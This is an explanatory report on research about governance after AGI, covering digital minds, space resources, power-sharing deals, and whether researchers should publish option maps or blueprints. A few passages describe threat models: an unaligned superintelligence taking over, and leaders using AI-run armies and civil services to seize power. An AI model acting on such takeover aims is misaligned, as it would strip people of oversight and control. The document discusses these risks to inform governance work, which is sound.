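# Mapping Options or Recommending Blueprints in Research on Governance after AGI

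## What research on governance after AGI produces

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful intellectual work that people can do. Several companies say they are trying to build it. A small number of researchers work on what the post-AGI order should be, meaning the institutions that would hold power, settle disputes and distribute resources once AGI exists. Much of their writing resembles ordinary political theory or law, and deals with constitutions, property rules, treaties and rights. But nobody has lived in the world these rules are for, and there could be little time to get them right.

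The worry about time comes from the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up research, including AI research, so much that decades of progress happen in years or less. AI systems would take over a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, which would then do still more of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, though they use the term more narrowly for a sudden acceleration of AI progress itself. Much depends on a quantity they call r, roughly the number of times AI software doubles in quality for each doubling of research effort. Once AI systems do all of the AI research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. The historical estimates they cite lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would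 run ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

That condition is very uncertain. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, have no data on which research tasks will be hard to automate, and judge that productivity gains so far fall short of the threshold. They still want governments to prepare for an explosion, because it would happen too fast for normal policymaking.

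### Three questions about the world after AGI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets out what an intelligence explosion would require of society. Will MacAskill, a moral philosopher at the research centre Forethought, and Fin Moorhouse set the threshold for AGI at outperforming 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, though their argument depends little on the exact threshold. They describe about ten "grand challenges", developments whose handling significantly affects how well present and future lives go. These include digital minds, space and political power, and each raises questions that someone will have to answer.

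A digital mind is an AI system that merits moral consideration for its own sake. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, uses the term for computer-based systems with a capacity for subjective experience, which is one possible ground for moral consideration. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already had to take a position on whether a company may copy or delete a system that might be conscious. To avoid irreversibly ruling out future options, it has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers, learned in training, that define the model) of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. In January 2026, Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, and Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists possible risks to the models' welfare among the downsides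 of retirement.

Keeping an AI system's weights only postpones the question of whether to delete it. A stored mind might also not want to come back. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the idea of a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading saved copies that had objected. Copying also complicates voting, because under a rule of one vote per running copy, most political power would go to whichever system copied itself fastest.

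For space, the question is who may claim its resources. The Sun gives off at least a billion times the energy that reaches Earth. A country a few months ahead in technology could send robots to build solar farms and factories in space, turning a temporary lead into a permanent one without attacking anyone. The law is unsettled, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to appropriate celestial bodies, but the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed laws that let their companies own what they extract.

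The question for political order is who controls the most capable AI. MacAskill said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that the project that builds AGI could become a de facto world government. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. An automated army and civil service loyal to one person would remove that check.

### Why anyone works on this before AGI exists

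MacAskill and Moorhouse take up an objection that would make most of this work premature. It holds that the only work worth doing now is alignment, which means making AI pursue the aims its developers intended. The argument is that if developers build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and fail to align it, it will take over and no space treaty will matter. If they succeed, it can write a better space treaty than people could.

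They agree that searching for drug candidates by hand today adds little if AI will soon do it far faster, and they would leave most work on nanotechnology for later too. But the objection holds only if the helpful AI arrives before the trouble does. It may not, and this is the reason for early work that is hardest to answer. A president or company chief already holds a good deal of power, so seizing the rest would take less AI capability than it would for an AI starting from nothing. The attempt could therefore come while AI is still only moderately capable. If it worked, those who seized power would own the superintelligence as well, and nobody else could use it to put things right.

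Early rules also tend to last. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the last significant international agreement on space stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, and whatever states decide about mining asteroids may become the model for far larger claims. In March 2025 they thought major new space agreements were likely by around 2027. The UN's talks look slower and less ambitious than they expected. A working group of its Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) has been discussing a text since COPUOS's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025). The transcript of the 2026 talks, COPUOS's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, records a plan for up to six more meetings, the first on 24 September 2026. One delegation said in that session that the existing law works and that states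 need no further binding agreements. A binding treaty by 2027 now seems unlikely, but recommended principles can also set a precedent, and these are still open to change.

Institutions also take time to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The bombing of Hiroshima would come three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. People and parliaments would not speed up to match. As a small example of institutional delay, they cite a Covid vaccine. The American regulator held a key meeting almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require 15 days' public notice. Superintelligence would not necessarily speed up treaty negotiations, and work on a new institution that takes five years to build needs to start five years before it is needed.

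Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to AGI. If the United States or China thought it had a one-in-five chance of ending up with everything, it could instead sign a deal that guaranteed it a fifth. The guaranteed fifth is worth more than the gamble if each additional share of the enormous gains matters less than the one before. The other country can reason the same way about its four-fifths. After the race, the winner has no reason to sign, because the deal would give it only part of what it could have in full.

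Enforcement is the weak point, because the deal has to bind the winner just when the winner has the most to gain by breaking it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, pressed him on this and also asked why the leading contenders would share with anyone else. MacAskill replied that a country that broke an explicit agreement would face more credible threats from all the others, and that a split between two powers would still be better than one owner. He said he had no great answers on how to design institutions that would hold. The argument shows that a chance exists now and will later disappear, but it is much less clear that anyone can use it.

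In the same interview, MacAskill gave another reason, which applies mostly to digital minds: people may ignore excellent advice. Information about farm animal suffering, for example, is easy to find but changes little. If the law starts by treating AI systems as ordinary software, those who profit from this will have the stronger position in any later debate.

All of this supports starting early, but it does not show that anyone should finish early. One of the paper's proposals would give people more time to decide. States could agree, at least for a while, to send no settlement missions beyond the Solar System, so that people can think the matter over with help from better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge how little anyone can foresee, noting that decision-makers in 1925 could not have predicted the century ahead. They therefore favour measures that look good across many possible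 futures, and a readiness to change one's mind on fundamentals. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill asked what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would be like, and answered, "I have no clue what that good society looks like."

Even so, the paper suggests that digital people could have rights to hold property, make contracts and bring lawsuits, and that simulating a living person without consent could be banned. The authors add that, for now, research into which rights would be desirable matters more than pushing for any of them. For space, the paper suggests banning ownership of resources outright, requiring UN approval, or establishing widely endorsed norms. Any of these could be temporary or begin only when some condition is met.

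### Four things a researcher can publish

Someone who has studied the question of who may claim resources beyond Earth can publish the result in four forms.

An **open-problem list** lists questions that need answers before a decision, without proposing answers. An author writing about space might ask whether a company that mines an asteroid gains any right to the asteroid itself, whether countries that cannot launch anything deserve a share, and how anyone would detect a violation.

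**Criteria**, which some authors call desiderata, are properties that any acceptable arrangement should have. An author states them without choosing an arrangement, and might require, for example, that no country can turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance and that later generations can undo the allocation.

An **option map** describes several rival arrangements and the assumptions, consequences and disputed judgements attached to each. For space, it would compare a ban on ownership, UN approval, a division among countries by GDP and the present law. The author would note, for instance, that rich states are more likely to sign an agreement to divide space by GDP, and that this division would carry today's inequality into space, perhaps permanently.

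A **blueprint** is a specific design, with its rules and institutions spelled out, which the author puts forward as the one to adopt or as a best guess. One could give a UN body the power to license every claim, fix each country's share by GDP, set the penalty for mining without a licence, and oblige states to renegotiate once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the Earth's. The duty to renegotiate is a revision trigger: an event or date, named in advance, at which people must reconsider a conclusion. (MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the same 1 per cent, but as a point at which restrictions might begin.)

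Research can produce questions, criteria, a map of options or a blueprint, and each leaves the reader less to decide than the one before. A reader who has only the questions may still conclude that the present law is good enough. A reader who accepts the criteria has to drop that view if the present law doesn't meet them, though many other arrangements may. A map still lets the reader choose, but from a set of options that someone else drew up, and it is easy to forget an arrangement that the author left out. A blueprint leaves the reader to accept, amend or reject it. None of these outputs is entirely neutral, because even a question can contain an assumption. For example, asking how countries should divide the Moon assumes that they should divide it.

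Documents often mix the four. The paper by MacAskill and Moorhouse contains open questions about digital minds, a short menu of options for space and a few fairly definite proposals. In one part, COPUOS's *Updated Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* combines principles on whose basic concepts the working group seems broadly to agree with wording from individual members that the group has not yet discussed in detail. The drafters explain which is which at the top, but a delegate who copies out one paragraph may leave out that explanation.

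### Hardening

That delegate could start what this report calls hardening, the process by which people come to treat a tentative idea as settled without new evidence for it. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that countries might agree to divide space resources among themselves, "perhaps in proportion with GDP or something". Suppose that a briefing note drops the "perhaps", a negotiator quotes the note, and five years later every other delegation has to argue against GDP shares. GDP shares would have become the default, the arrangement that people adopt or assume unless someone argues successfully for another, even though nobody had learned anything more about whether they are fair or workable.

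The risk is probably greater in a field with few researchers, where a first proposal has few alternatives. *Futures with Digital Minds* reports that research on AI governance and policy rarely mentions digital minds, and MacAskill knew of almost no sustained work on their economic and political rights.

Researchers and those who judge their work therefore face two questions. The first is which of the four outputs to produce. A finished design might be useful in a political opening (a short period when leaders are suddenly willing to adopt a large reform), but it might also shut out better ideas that nobody has had yet. The second is how to keep people from treating a tentative conclusion as settled once they begin to use it.

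## Choosing between a map and a recommendation

A researcher might spend a year studying how countries should divide resources in space and come to prefer one arrangement. She could then publish an option map that compares it with the alternatives, or a blueprint for that arrangement alone. Open-problem lists and criteria count as maps here, since they also leave the choice to the reader. The better choice depends largely on three things she can only guess at: how soon a political opening will come, how good her design is, and how hard it would be to replace once people were used to it.

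### The case for mapping first

The most obvious reason to start with a map is that nobody knows enough to choose. People can draft an agreement under uncertainty if they can list what might happen. For example, a farmer and a miller who cannot foresee the harvest can still agree on one price for a good year and another for a bad one. Nobody can write such a list for the world after AGI. A treaty that gave every person an equal share of the Sun's energy would look clear today, but it would become useless once someone had to decide whether a digital mind with a thousand copies counts as one person or a thousand.

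But ignorance makes maps worse too, because an author who cannot foresee the main developments will probably miss some of the main options. Waiting helps only if knowledge improves before the decision is due, which is far from certain. The 67 experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* in early 2025 gave a median probability of 90 per cent that digital minds are possible in principle, but this broad agreement settles almost nothing about whether such minds should own property or vote. Philosophers have argued about consciousness for centuries. If the next five years of research do not end the argument, society will have to choose between drawing up a poor design now and rushing one later.

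A second argument for mapping is that some mistakes cannot be undone. *Some preconditions for effective digital minds governance* calls it unwise to replace strategic groundwork with trying something and learning from the result, even though no strategy for digital minds is known to work. A bad start could end the whole effort early, and there may not be time for even harmless experiments before the stakes become high.

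This is a good reason not to adopt a bad rule, but a weaker reason not to publish a proposed one, because most proposals never become rules. The effects of doing nothing can also be hard to reverse. MacAskill had this worry about a law that starts by treating AI systems as ordinary software.

The third argument is that a few researchers have no mandate to choose for everyone, and these researchers are unusually alike. People in the field say it relies heavily on Western analytic philosophy and on computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for a mind. They know very few researchers in China who work on the subject. A Christian who asks whether an AI could have a soul, or a Chinese scholar who starts from harmony between humans and machines, might draw up an entirely different set of options.

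Recommending a constitution for humans and digital minds is less like recommending a carbon tax than it seems. Neither recommendation is a decision, and nobody thinks an economist needs a mandate to recommend a tax that parliament still has to pass. But hundreds of economists will explain what is wrong with the tax, while the first detailed constitution might meet no critic who had thought about it for more than a few hours.

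The last argument, that ideal designs tend to suppress pluralism, is much older than AI. It now applies to AI ideal governance, a branch of research that Allan Dafoe identified in 2018. Researchers in this branch ask what the institutions and norms around AI should eventually look like, whereas most AI governance research starts from existing institutions. For example, they might ask what a company truly committed to safety would write into its constitution. Critics of utopias have two reasons to think such work is dangerous.

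One objection to recommending a single ideal for the whole future is that people differ, so it might force a vast number of beings into a life that suits only its author. The philosopher Robert Nozick listed Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the Buddha, Frank Sinatra and several dozen others, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. Defenders of ideal governance reply that people can design institutions without prescribing how anyone lives, and that a utopia can have freedom as its main principle. When Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI and philanthropy, polled people on several imaginary utopias, the one built around freedom did much better than the less liberal ones.

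The other danger is that an attractive enough goal can seem to justify any means of reaching it. Karl Popper thought that utopianism leads to violence for this reason, and a vivid picture of life after AGI might lead people to drop ordinary safeguards to get there sooner. The defenders answer that an ideal can be provisional, and that people can change it when they think of a better one. They add that an ideal, like a philosopher's thought experiment, can sharpen thinking by showing what a principle would mean in practice. They admit that readers may still not behave sensibly, and that ideals need a culture in which people examine their views and change their minds.

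These replies show that ideal designs can be safe, but not that they usually are, which is what someone about to publish one would want to know. Neutrality about how people live is also harder to achieve here than in Nozick's case. A constitution can leave out religion and marriage, but it has to define who is a citizen, which is the main dispute about digital minds.

The defenders also argue that comparing positive goals is useful even if nobody carries out the plan. This is their reply to the complaint that AI is too unpredictable for anyone to set such goals, and it supports mapping options at least as much as recommending one. In 2021, for example, the World Economic Forum published six attractive futures for work. In some, machines do the dull jobs and people keep the fulfilling ones, which suggests building AI that works alongside people. In others, machines do everything, which makes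 a universal basic income more urgent. Readers see these different priorities by comparing the futures. MacAskill's viatopia, a condition from which many good futures remain within reach, is another way to avoid choosing a final destination.

### Issue advocates and honest brokers

Roger Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, distinguishes issue advocates from honest brokers of policy alternatives. An issue advocate tries to reduce the range of choice, often to a single option, while an honest broker tries to clarify or widen the range and leaves the choice to the people who have to make it. His example of an honest broker is a travel website such as Expedia, which shows customers the available flights without telling them which to take. In Pielke's terms, the author of a blueprint is an issue advocate and the author of an option map is an honest broker. Pielke also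 describes two other roles, the pure scientist, who prefers to stay out of policy, and the science arbiter, who answers factual questions from decision makers.

Pielke calls advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy and wants people in all four roles. But he objects to stealth advocacy, in which experts present the policy they prefer as something science requires. In his book on the subject, he also says that advocacy is crowding out the other roles, especially honest brokering.

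Which role fits depends on the situation. A broker may have nothing to add if advocacy groups already cover the available options between them. Pielke thinks brokers are most useful when politics is in gridlock or when a subject demands highly specialised knowledge, and their work then includes inventing options nobody had seen. In his example, an expert can help people facing a tornado simply by saying where it is heading, since they all want to survive, but no forecast will settle national abortion policy because people disagree about what matters.

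Questions about the post-AGI order are more like Pielke's abortion example than his tornado example, because people disagree about values, such as what anyone would owe a digital mind. The facts are also less certain. Few politicians could name the options without help, and there are too few advocates to cover them all. By Pielke's tests, the field needs brokers more than another advocate.

A review in American Scientist traces the roles in Pielke's scheme to two pictures of democracy, which give experts different standing. In the one Pielke names after James Madison, experts, like everyone else, lend their knowledge to competing interests, and good policy comes out of the contest. In the one he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts set out the choices so that others can decide. A researcher who recommends a blueprint and trusts rivals to correct it is relying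 on Madison's picture, and that works only if the rivals exist.

Even so, a researcher working alone has reasons to hesitate before claiming to be a broker. Pielke says one person can hardly do the job, since everyone has biases and nobody knows everything that matters. He would give it to a committee, ideally one with official authority and good connections to policymakers. The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science* describes the broker as someone with no stake in the outcome, but people who choose to work on digital minds usually care what happens to them. If our space researcher is already convinced that one option is best, an open recommendation may mislead readers less than a map with a hidden slant towards that option.

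4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* takes a position between the two roles, borrowed from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom held that all analysis serves some constituency. If so, maps aren't neutral either, and the analyst should admit this and be a "thoughtful partisan" who works openly from certain values but tries to help people solve a problem together, without narrowing their choices. An author could do this by mapping the options and clearly marking the one they favour.

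### The case for recommending

*Carving up the future* argues that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, powerful groups could settle the long-term future as quickly, and with as little knowledge, as Spain and Portugal divided the Americas. Columbus returned from a single voyage to the Caribbean in March 1493, and within 15 months the two countries had agreed on a dividing line. They had no maps, and people did not agree that Columbus had found a new continent. Brazilians still speak Portuguese because of that line. When AI research speeds up, the people in charge will be confused and short of time, so they may copy language from whatever "seed documents" someone has already written.

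The essay cites two precedents. The first is Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who saw the aftermath of the Battle of Solferino and wrote a book about it that included concrete proposals. A general and a charitable society in Geneva took up the proposals, a committee of five organised a conference, and the first Geneva Convention followed. The second is the US Constitution, whose drafters borrowed from earlier thinkers such as John Locke.

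Both examples are successes, and nobody has counted the books of concrete proposals that were ignored. The seed documents that *Carving up the future* describes are also more modest than a blueprint for dividing the galaxy. The paper favors agreement on how to decide over agreement on outcomes, along with a ban on things that nearly everyone would rule out, such as immortal sadistic dictators and minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. It says that dividing up the Solar System now seems much too soon.

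Legislators in several US states have introduced bills to deny AI systems rights, responsibilities and legal personhood, without waiting for philosophers to settle the questions involved. Some of the bills declare that AI cannot be conscious. If the people who have thought longest about digital minds offer legislators only questions, legislators will take their proposals from others. This is a real drawback of only mapping options, but a researcher can reduce it without designing a whole legal order. It is enough to oppose a bill that settles consciousness by statute by stating a criterion, such as that the law should be able to change when the science does, and showing that the bill fails it.

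### What the White House accord drew on

A rapid shift in American politics in September 2026 offered a small test of whether prepared designs are adopted. On 14 September President Trump dismissed worries about AI as a trick. Fifteen days later he and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, he called it "almost like a constitution", although no court can enforce it.

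The text of the pledge took days to write. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, cites an unnamed source who dates the idea to a state dinner the week before the signing. At the dinner, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, sat next to the Speaker of the House and talked with him about AI rules. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about a set of principles and sent a draft to other executives, and that Huang helped bring other companies on board.

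The resulting text is about 300 words long. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor and appoint a board committee that receives the reports. This closely resembles how large companies already check their accounts. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text does not create a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

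A more demanding proposal called for an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, the non-profit body that polices American securities firms. The Vietnamese news site 24h, citing Politico, reports in *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng* that Zuckerberg argued against it in a call with Trump in August. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that argues for halting work on superintelligence, is a complete draft treaty. It includes best-guess numbers to make the text feel more concrete, while the accord contains nothing comparable.

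The episode only partly supports the case for recommending. Someone with a draft did shape the outcome, but he wrote it in less than a week, and unlike other authors he had a seat beside the Speaker and the phone numbers of the other signatories. Press accounts trace the wording to his draft, not to any published design. The accord also doesn't cover digital minds, property in space or the shape of government after AGI, so it can't show what would happen if leaders suddenly wanted rules for those.

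The opening was still there in early October. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) says the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that Trump's own post set no timeline. Clayton, who used to head the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to how financial regulators developed risk models with the industry. An executive order also requires the government to propose a federal definition of super intelligence within 60 days of 29 September. With such short deadlines, officials will probably use models they already know, and so far those come from finance.

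### Agreements that lapse if people wait

Waiting can also remove an option. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract while neither knows whether lightning will strike the house, but after a strike the insurer has no reason to offer one. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse argues that some agreements about the world after AGI are similar, and that if people don't make them early, they never will.

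The largest is the sharing deal between the United States and China that MacAskill defended in his interview. Moorhouse gives a numerical example in which each country has an even chance of winning 10,000 units of resources, and the loser is left with 1. Each cares about the order of magnitude of what it owns, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth the same to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000. The gain from a deal shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win. On the same assumptions, a country with a 99 per cent chance of winning would need at least 9,120 of the 10,000 units to accept a deal.

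The same example suggests that the deadline may be less pressing than "early or never" implies. Both countries would still prefer an even split to the race until one of them had roughly a 92 per cent chance of winning. But in an intelligence explosion, the odds could go from 60 per cent to 95 in a few months. The result also depends heavily on the assumption about orders of magnitude. A government that valued every unit equally would have no reason to sign, because the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to it, slightly more than the even split.

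Private individuals could make similar deals. A financially cautious person could give up part of a possible windfall from space in return for a guaranteed minimum. Two philanthropists could agree that one will pay the other if a particular moral theory turns out to be right, with an AI they both trust acting as judge. Moorhouse sees a legal obstacle to many of these deals, since courts in common-law countries generally will not enforce a promise of income from a contract that does not exist yet.

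He takes seriously the opposite worry, that people would be deciding before they are ready. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and had never dealt with a stock market, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became enormously rich.

Moorhouse proposes safeguards against bad deals. People might have to pass a test showing they understand what they are signing. A court, or a future AI model that both sides had agreed on, could void a deal that was clearly ill-judged given what anyone could have known at the time. Society could also cap the share of future resources a person may stake, perhaps at 10 per cent, to limit the damage from the worst mistake. States could begin with a treaty that covers only the resources they expect to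 use within 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth to them.

Each of these has weaknesses, as he acknowledges. Somebody has to decide what counts as understanding. A judge has to tell a genuine error from the regret of a person who lost the bet. A treaty with an end date may lead the parties to compete for a stronger position before they renegotiate.

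Moorhouse is fairly unsure whether a deal between great powers could hold, though more hopeful than not. He considers mutual inspection like that used in the SALT and START nuclear treaties, AI systems that each side programs to punish any breach, and a jointly built military under AI control. A commenter on the short version, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, was less hopeful and pointed out that history is full of powerful parties breaking deals they made when they were weaker.

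If Moorhouse is right, someone should draft terms for power-sharing now, including the caps and the conditions for voiding a deal. His argument gives much less reason to hurry with, say, a full charter of rights for digital minds, because the value of a good charter does not depend mainly on nobody knowing who will win.

### What 29 experts on digital minds advised

Between February and April 2026, researchers who want to help start digital minds governance as a field interviewed 29 experts, most of them for about an hour. They chose people whose work suggested they would have something useful to say. The group consisted of nine philosophers, five legal scholars, five people from nonprofits and field-building, four researchers on consciousness or cognitive science, four policy and governance professionals, and two people who work on model welfare and ethics at AI companies.

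Almost all of the experts opposed legislation on digital minds for now. A few had mixed views and tended to favour narrow legal steps, and one supported legislation of some kind. Many of the opponents' reasons also support mapping: the science is unsettled, nobody knows which policies would help, and an early law could lock in a framework that is hard to reverse. Others were political. Campaigners who raise false alarms could lose credibility, interest groups could retaliate, and a major law that few voters had asked for could look undemocratic. Some experts also worried that legal protection for AI systems might make them harder to control.

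All 27 experts who discussed the state bills against AI personhood with the interviewers had concerns about them. Some thought a ban was premature and feared it would prevent mutually beneficial trade between humans and AI systems. Others thought legislatures should not rule on a scientific question. But the experts generally agreed that today's AI systems should not have rights, and many doubted that the bills would make much difference. These experts therefore opposed both laws to protect digital minds and laws to deny them personhood, which makes sense if the aim is to keep the question open.

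International coordination among experts was far more popular. All 25 who discussed it thought it looked good under a wide range of assumptions. Such a group, if it ever gained official standing, would be this field's closest equivalent to the committee Pielke wants for honest brokering.

The experts also asked, but did not settle, whether policies made now affect the long-run future at all. Larger historical forces may override them, in which case a blueprint for digital minds does little good or harm, and researchers would do better to study those forces. Or early rules may shape everything built on them, as early choices in technology often do. The interviewers took this second possibility as a reason for delay, but it is also a reason to worry about leaving the first rules to whoever happens to write them. It therefore makes the choice between a map and a recommendation more important,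 but doesn't show which is better.

Interviews like these can show which arguments people in the field find convincing, and that lawyers, philosophers and policy specialists can arrive at the same advice, but not how common a view is among experts at large. The interviewers say that their group leaned towards people involved in AI safety research in the United States and Britain. They did not ask everyone the same questions, and they paraphrased the answers. The 27 interviewees were not a random sample. If they had been, their unanimity would make it unlikely that more than about a tenth of the population they were drawn from disagreed. People in a field this small also read the same papers and talk to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement of 27 people who formed their opinions independently.

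I would not read much into the vote for international coordination, because the interviewers were already preparing a related project and experts lose nothing by approving of talks among experts. The opposition to legislation is more informative, because people who work on AI welfare have more reason than most to want laws that protect it. But the experts were advising against passing laws, and hardly any of their advice applies to a researcher who drafts a law and publishes it for criticism.

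### A worked decision rule

A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the main considerations conflict. It assumes that society adopts one arrangement, once, and that the arrangement turns out either well or badly.

- w is the chance that a political opening comes before better research exists.
- c is the chance of a good result from today's blueprint.
- c0 is the chance of a good result if leaders have no blueprint and improvise.
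- c1 is the chance of a good result from a later, better design.
- h is the chance that today's blueprint displaces the later one, because people have come to treat it as the default.

If the researcher publishes nothing, leaders improvise in an early opening and use the later design in a late one. The chance of a good result is wc0 + (1 − w)c1. If she publishes her blueprint, leaders use it in an early opening. In a late one they use the better design unless the old blueprint has displaced it, so the chance becomes wc + (1 − w)(hc + (1 − h)c1). Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the change that publishing makes:

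w(c − c0) − (1 − w)h(c1 − c)

The first part is what she gains by having something ready, and the second is what she loses when an old design blocks a better one. The table keeps c at 0.4, c0 at 0.25 and c1 at 0.6, and varies the other two.

| Case | w | h | Gain | Loss | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.042 | +0.003 |
| Blueprint easier to replace | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.014 | +0.031 |
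| Early opening less likely | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.054 | −0.039 |

With the starting values, publishing raises the chance of a good result by 0.3 of a percentage point, which is too small to matter when every input is a guess. The other two rows are more useful. An author can do little about w, but she has some influence over h through how she writes and presents the design. If an early opening has only a 10 per cent chance, publishing is worthwhile only if she can get h below about 0.08.

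The worry about silence affects the calculation through c0. Suppose that in an early opening leaders would copy somebody else's bad draft rather than improvise from nothing, so that c0 is 0.15. With the other starting values unchanged, the net change rises from +0.003 to +0.033.

The rule can also estimate the value of a map. If a map displaces nothing and only helps leaders improvise a little better, raising c0 from 0.25 to 0.30, then with w at 0.3 it is worth +0.015. This is five times the value of the blueprint in the first row and about half the value of the easily replaced blueprint in the second.

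The rule leaves out several considerations. It assumes that leaders in a hurry will find and use the blueprint, but most proposals are ignored. An ignored blueprint brings neither the gain nor the loss, though its author has still spent a year on it. The rule also treats every result as final. If people can later repair a bad arrangement without much difficulty, it matters less whether the first one was improvised, and a blueprint can block a better design only temporarily. Finally, the rule holds c1 fixed, although a detailed proposal can expose errors that make the later design better.

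The author also has to estimate c, the quality of her own design, and people tend to think well of their own designs. If the true figure is 0.35 rather than 0.4, the value in the first row falls from +0.003 to about −0.02.

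## Writing open-problem lists and criteria

In the worked example, a map was worth having even if it only helped hurried leaders improvise a little better. Of the ways to help them, open-problem lists and criteria take the least work, but they are easy to write badly. Forty deep questions about AI don't help a legislator who can't tell which of them should affect her vote on a bill.

### From a decision to a list of questions

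An author starts by naming a decision and the people who will make it, rather than a broad topic such as the future of digital minds. For example, a parliament may vote fairly soon on whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can own property. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill expects early decisions about AI rights, partly because companies are already legal persons and there may be economic arguments for giving capable agents similar rights.

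Next, the author asks which questions could change the decision. A simple test is to imagine two opposite answers to a question and see whether anyone would vote differently. The question of whether the mind is purely physical fails this test. *Digital Minds* (Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, 2024) points out that people can investigate whether an AI system might be conscious without settling that dispute. The question of whether a court could make an AI agent pay for damage it causes passes, because a legislator who likes the idea of ownership might still vote against it if the answer is no.

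A good list of open problems mentions any action that would make answering a question unnecessary. For example, if nobody knows which of several features indicate consciousness, developers can build systems that have all of them or none, which leaves less doubt about whether any particular system is conscious.

An open-problem list should then separate questions of value from questions of fact. "Can this system suffer?" is mostly factual. "How much should people spend to avoid a one-in-ten chance that it suffers?" is about values, and neuroscience cannot answer it. "Does this system deserve property?" mixes the two, so two people can argue about it without noticing that one doubts the facts and the other rejects the principle. The separation is never complete. Some philosophers think that only a being with pleasant or unpleasant experiences can be better or worse off, while others think that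 certain kinds of agency would be enough, even without consciousness. They would still disagree about which systems can be better or worse off even if the science of consciousness were complete.

Each question also needs a date or event after which an answer comes too late. Mogensen and colleagues think major progress in the science of consciousness would be especially valuable but will probably not come in time to prevent serious confusion over the next few years. A list for a vote in 2028 should therefore warn legislators that they will probably have to vote without it. The list could instead ask for something researchers might deliver by then, such as a rough probability of consciousness for each type of system. MacAskill expects perhaps only a few years between people realising that large-scale space settlement is coming and the settlement itself, so researchers need to produce answers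 before politicians want them.

The last step is to identify what each question assumes. The author can complete the sentence "This question makes sense only if...", then either make the assumption a separate question or tell the reader that the list relies on it.

### Three lists compared

Mogensen and colleagues say their six topics reflect their training as philosophers. They want research on how to test AI systems for consciousness, how to recognise pleasure and pain in them, whether consciousness is possible outside living things, what rules should govern the creation of digital minds, which mental traits give a being moral status, and whether it would be wrong to create minds that are happy to serve.

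The question about creating digital minds is a good model: should researchers be free to build systems that are plausible candidates for consciousness? If so, what norms should apply? If not, what would make the red lines effective and verifiable? Both supporters and opponents of a ban can use this question.

The list is less useful to someone choosing between topics, because the authors do not rank them and rarely say who would act on an answer. They also define a digital mind as a conscious individual, which excludes agents without consciousness. But under moral status they leave open whether such agents could have a welfare of their own, and mention philosophers who think so.

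The agenda at the end of *How to Make the Future Better* currently puts applied research ahead of theoretical research, because MacAskill thinks applied work is more likely to affect decisions. He names eight developments, including space settlement, AI rights, powerful persuasion technology and very accurate lie detection, and suggests three tasks for each: a quick estimate of how much it matters, work on how to govern it, and a list of concrete actions. That makes 24 projects, but researchers could use the eight quick estimates to decide which of the other 16 to skip.

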